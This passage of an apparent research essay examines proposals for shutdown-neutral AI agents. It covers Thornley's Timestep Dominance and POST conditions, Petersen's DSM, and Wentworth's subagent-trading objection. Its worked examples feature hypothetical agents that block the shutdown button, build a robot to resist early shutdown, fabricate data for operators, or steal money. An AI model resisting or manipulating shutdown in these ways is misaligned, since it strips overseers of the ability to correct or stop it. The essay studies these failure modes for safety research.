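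Sorting by shutdown time therefore removes the compulsion in a natural case, where an agent delays shutdown to finish some work. Its effect on the commenter's example of temporary inactivity is less clear. Thornley's courses of events end at shutdown, so we would have to decide whether an agent that shuts down and later restarts has one course of events or two. If we count the temporary shutdown as a pause within a longer course of events, A and A+ could still belong to the same group and the first step would still be mandatory.

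### Trading one completion against another

The commenter's example is part of a broader objection. In the shutdown case, Wentworth's committee has two subagents. One always wants the button to be pressed, and ranks outcomes only if it is. The other always wants the button not to be pressed, and ranks outcomes only if it isn't. Wentworth worries that the two will trade, and that the committee would then try to cause or prevent the press whenever doing so was especially beneficial.

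Petersen accepted that such collusion looks like the main initial obstacle to building an agent out of subagents. But he said his own results concern a single agent with one incomplete set of preferences and don't rely on subagents.

The commenter thought this made no difference, because a single agent could notice that its preferences split into separate parts and trade one possible completion against another, gaining resources without making things worse by the standards of any completion. Petersen replied that his theorems rule out the agent doing predictably better by its own preferences, and asked for a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to following DSM. The commenter answered that this missed the point, since perhaps nobody can improve on a DSM agent because it is already making these trades.

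Petersen then asked for an example: a decision tree, what DSM requires in it, why the agent is untrammelled by his definition, and why the result is a problem. The tree that leads from A through B to A+ is such an example. DSM requires the first trade, and the agent is untrammelled because the two outcomes that were permissible at the start remain permissible. The result is a problem because the agent has to influence the button.

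We can construct an example closer to the committee's trade from Petersen's two-summer tree. Suppose the agent works on Monday and Tuesday, and somebody restarts it overnight if necessary. Unless it interferes, nobody will press the button on Monday, and somebody will press it on Tuesday. If it leaves the button alone on both days, it gets A and then B. It can change either day's result, and gains a coin each time it does:

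- If it only prevents Tuesday's press, it gets A and then A+.
- If it only arranges a press on Monday, it gets B+ and then B.
- If it does both, it gets B+ and then A+.

Suppose the agent compares packages by matching up their contents in any order. Leaving the button alone on both days gives it one A-outcome and one B-outcome. Interfering on both days gives it one of each, both with an extra coin. So leaving the button alone on both days is dominated, and DSM forbids it. The agent has to interfere at least once, but it doesn't have to make the committee's full trade, since the other two packages are also undominated.

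If the agent compares the packages day by day instead, it has no preference between A and B+ on Monday or between B and A+ on Tuesday. It may then leave the button alone. Sorting the packages by when somebody presses the button also blocks the trade, because presses on Monday and Tuesday belong to different groups. DSM takes the agent's preferences over packages as given, so it doesn't determine which comparison the agent will use.

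Petersen says in his conclusion that anyone raising worries of this kind needs to engage with the preference structure and the available trees. The two-day example supports him, but it also shows that doing so can confirm the worry. His theorem that some gaps always stay open doesn't rule out the trade, because the gap between the best A-outcome and the best B-outcome stays open throughout the example.

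Chance events allow a similar trade even if we sort outcomes by shutdown time. In an example Thornley calls "managing the news", an agent that has already earned $2 is waiting for the result of a coin toss. If the toss goes one way, the agent will shut down late and earn nothing more. If it goes the other way, the agent will probably shut down early, but will earn another $3 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist an early shutdown in the second case.

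| | Late shutdown, $2 in total | Early shutdown, $2 in total | Late shutdown, $5 in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| With the robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The agent's expected earnings given an early shutdown are $2 whether or not it builds the robot. Given a late shutdown, building the robot raises them from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns then happen when there is money to be made. Thornley's agent therefore builds the robot, since doing so is better given a late shutdown and no worse given an early one.

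Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but expects it to cause little trouble in practice. Building the robot would normally use some resources, and the agent would refuse if it used too many. If the agent did build one, it would choose the method that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily. These replies depend on the resources required and on human oversight, not on whether the gaps persist.

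### How the shutdown proposal has dealt with trammelling

In his reply to Wentworth, Thornley conceded more than Petersen did. He wrote that agents with incomplete preferences who stick to plans get trammelled in money pumps, in the sense that they act as if they had completed their preferences.

But he argued that this wouldn't make the agent resist shutdown. Trammelling only turns gaps into strict preferences, and doesn't overturn strict preferences that the agent already has. His proposal gives the agent a strict preference against resisting, through a principle called Timestep Dominance. This principle requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good given shutdown at each possible time, and better given shutdown at some time.

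In Thornley's example, an agent can leave the button alone or block it. Blocking it lowers the agent's utility by one unit immediately but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Total utility if early | Chance of late shutdown | Total utility if late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

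An agent that maximised expected total utility would block the button, since blocking gives it 1.8 instead of 1.2. But leaving the button alone is better whether shutdown comes early or late, so Timestep Dominance requires it.

To undo this, trammelling would have to turn the gap between an early shutdown with utility 1 and a late shutdown with utility 2 into a preference for the second. Thornley says this could happen only if the agent first faced a direct choice between those two outcomes and later the choice between leaving and blocking. The agent would also have to give zero probability at first to some outcomes in the later choice, such as a late shutdown with utility 3, and then come to think them possible. He expects competent agents not to change their beliefs in this way, though he described this as new thinking that he was not yet confident about.

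But Petersen calls such changes awareness growth, and he accepts that they can cause some trammelling. Thornley's defence therefore leaves out the one case in which both think a gap can close. The defence could still be right, since trammelling would have to overcome a strict preference. But nobody has shown what happens when an agent with Timestep Dominance discovers that it didn't know all the possible shutdown times.

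Another commenter asked what would happen if an agent could resist shutdown without giving up any resources. The agent might have spare computing capacity, or inventing data for its operators might take fewer resources than gathering it. Leaving the button alone would then not timestep-dominate resisting. In his 2025 account, Thornley argues that resisting will almost always mean giving up some resources, and that in the remaining cases the agent will resist only by accident or in obvious ways that take few resources.

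The 2025 account also changes where the gaps matter. Thornley now calls the central condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that meets it has preferences only between courses of events with the same shutdown time. Training would teach the agent to choose at random between courses of events with different shutdown times. The method worked when Thornley and his co-authors tested it on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

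With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. If every option in deployment leaves the same shutdown times possible, the agent has complete preferences over all the options it will face. The gaps matter in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the odds of shutdown. On this account, a deployed agent that behaves as though its preferences were complete has not failed, as long as those preferences are the right ones.

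Agents might still get rid of their gaps to avoid money pumps, and Thornley needs them not to. He answers that they can avoid money pumps by choosing resolutely instead. He thinks it matters little whether philosophers would call this irrational, since the aim is to build an agent that behaves in a certain way. His answer removes one motive for completing the preferences, but it doesn't address the committee's motive, which was to gain resources by trading.

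One of the further conditions addresses a gap that DSM leaves on costly switching. It requires that if an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it must prefer not to pay to change their probabilities. Thornley compares this to a customer who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel and won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. But the condition applies only when every outcome keeps some chance of happening, so it doesn't forbid paying to replace A with B− for certain.

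Ignoring the odds of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work legally for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it avoids an early shutdown. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, while working makes it 1 per cent likely. The agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether the shutdown is early or late. Its expected earnings are then $3, compared with $100 from working. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down without it resisting and retrain it to care about not stealing.

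Thorstad argues that technical strategies for the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. He also thinks that the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown in catastrophic situations needs more assumptions and evidence than its supporters have given. If so, it is harder to tell whether the added safety is worth the lost performance. His criticism would apply even if every gap that Thornley needs stayed open permanently.

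Some later discussion has moved away from money pumps. A forum essay from May 2026 argues that useful agents need not try to optimise the whole world, and mentions a rule that avoids sure losses by looking back at earlier actions. But it relies more on the possibility that an agent could have complete preferences over its own actions as well as their results. Such an agent could value leaving the button alone without having a preferential gap. The essay suggests asking directly which kinds of agent are easier to train, more competitive and more likely to stay stable as AI systems take over AI research. It leaves open how we could check that a trained preference about actions would survive the agent's reflection. Wentworth and the commenter asked a similar question about preferential gaps.
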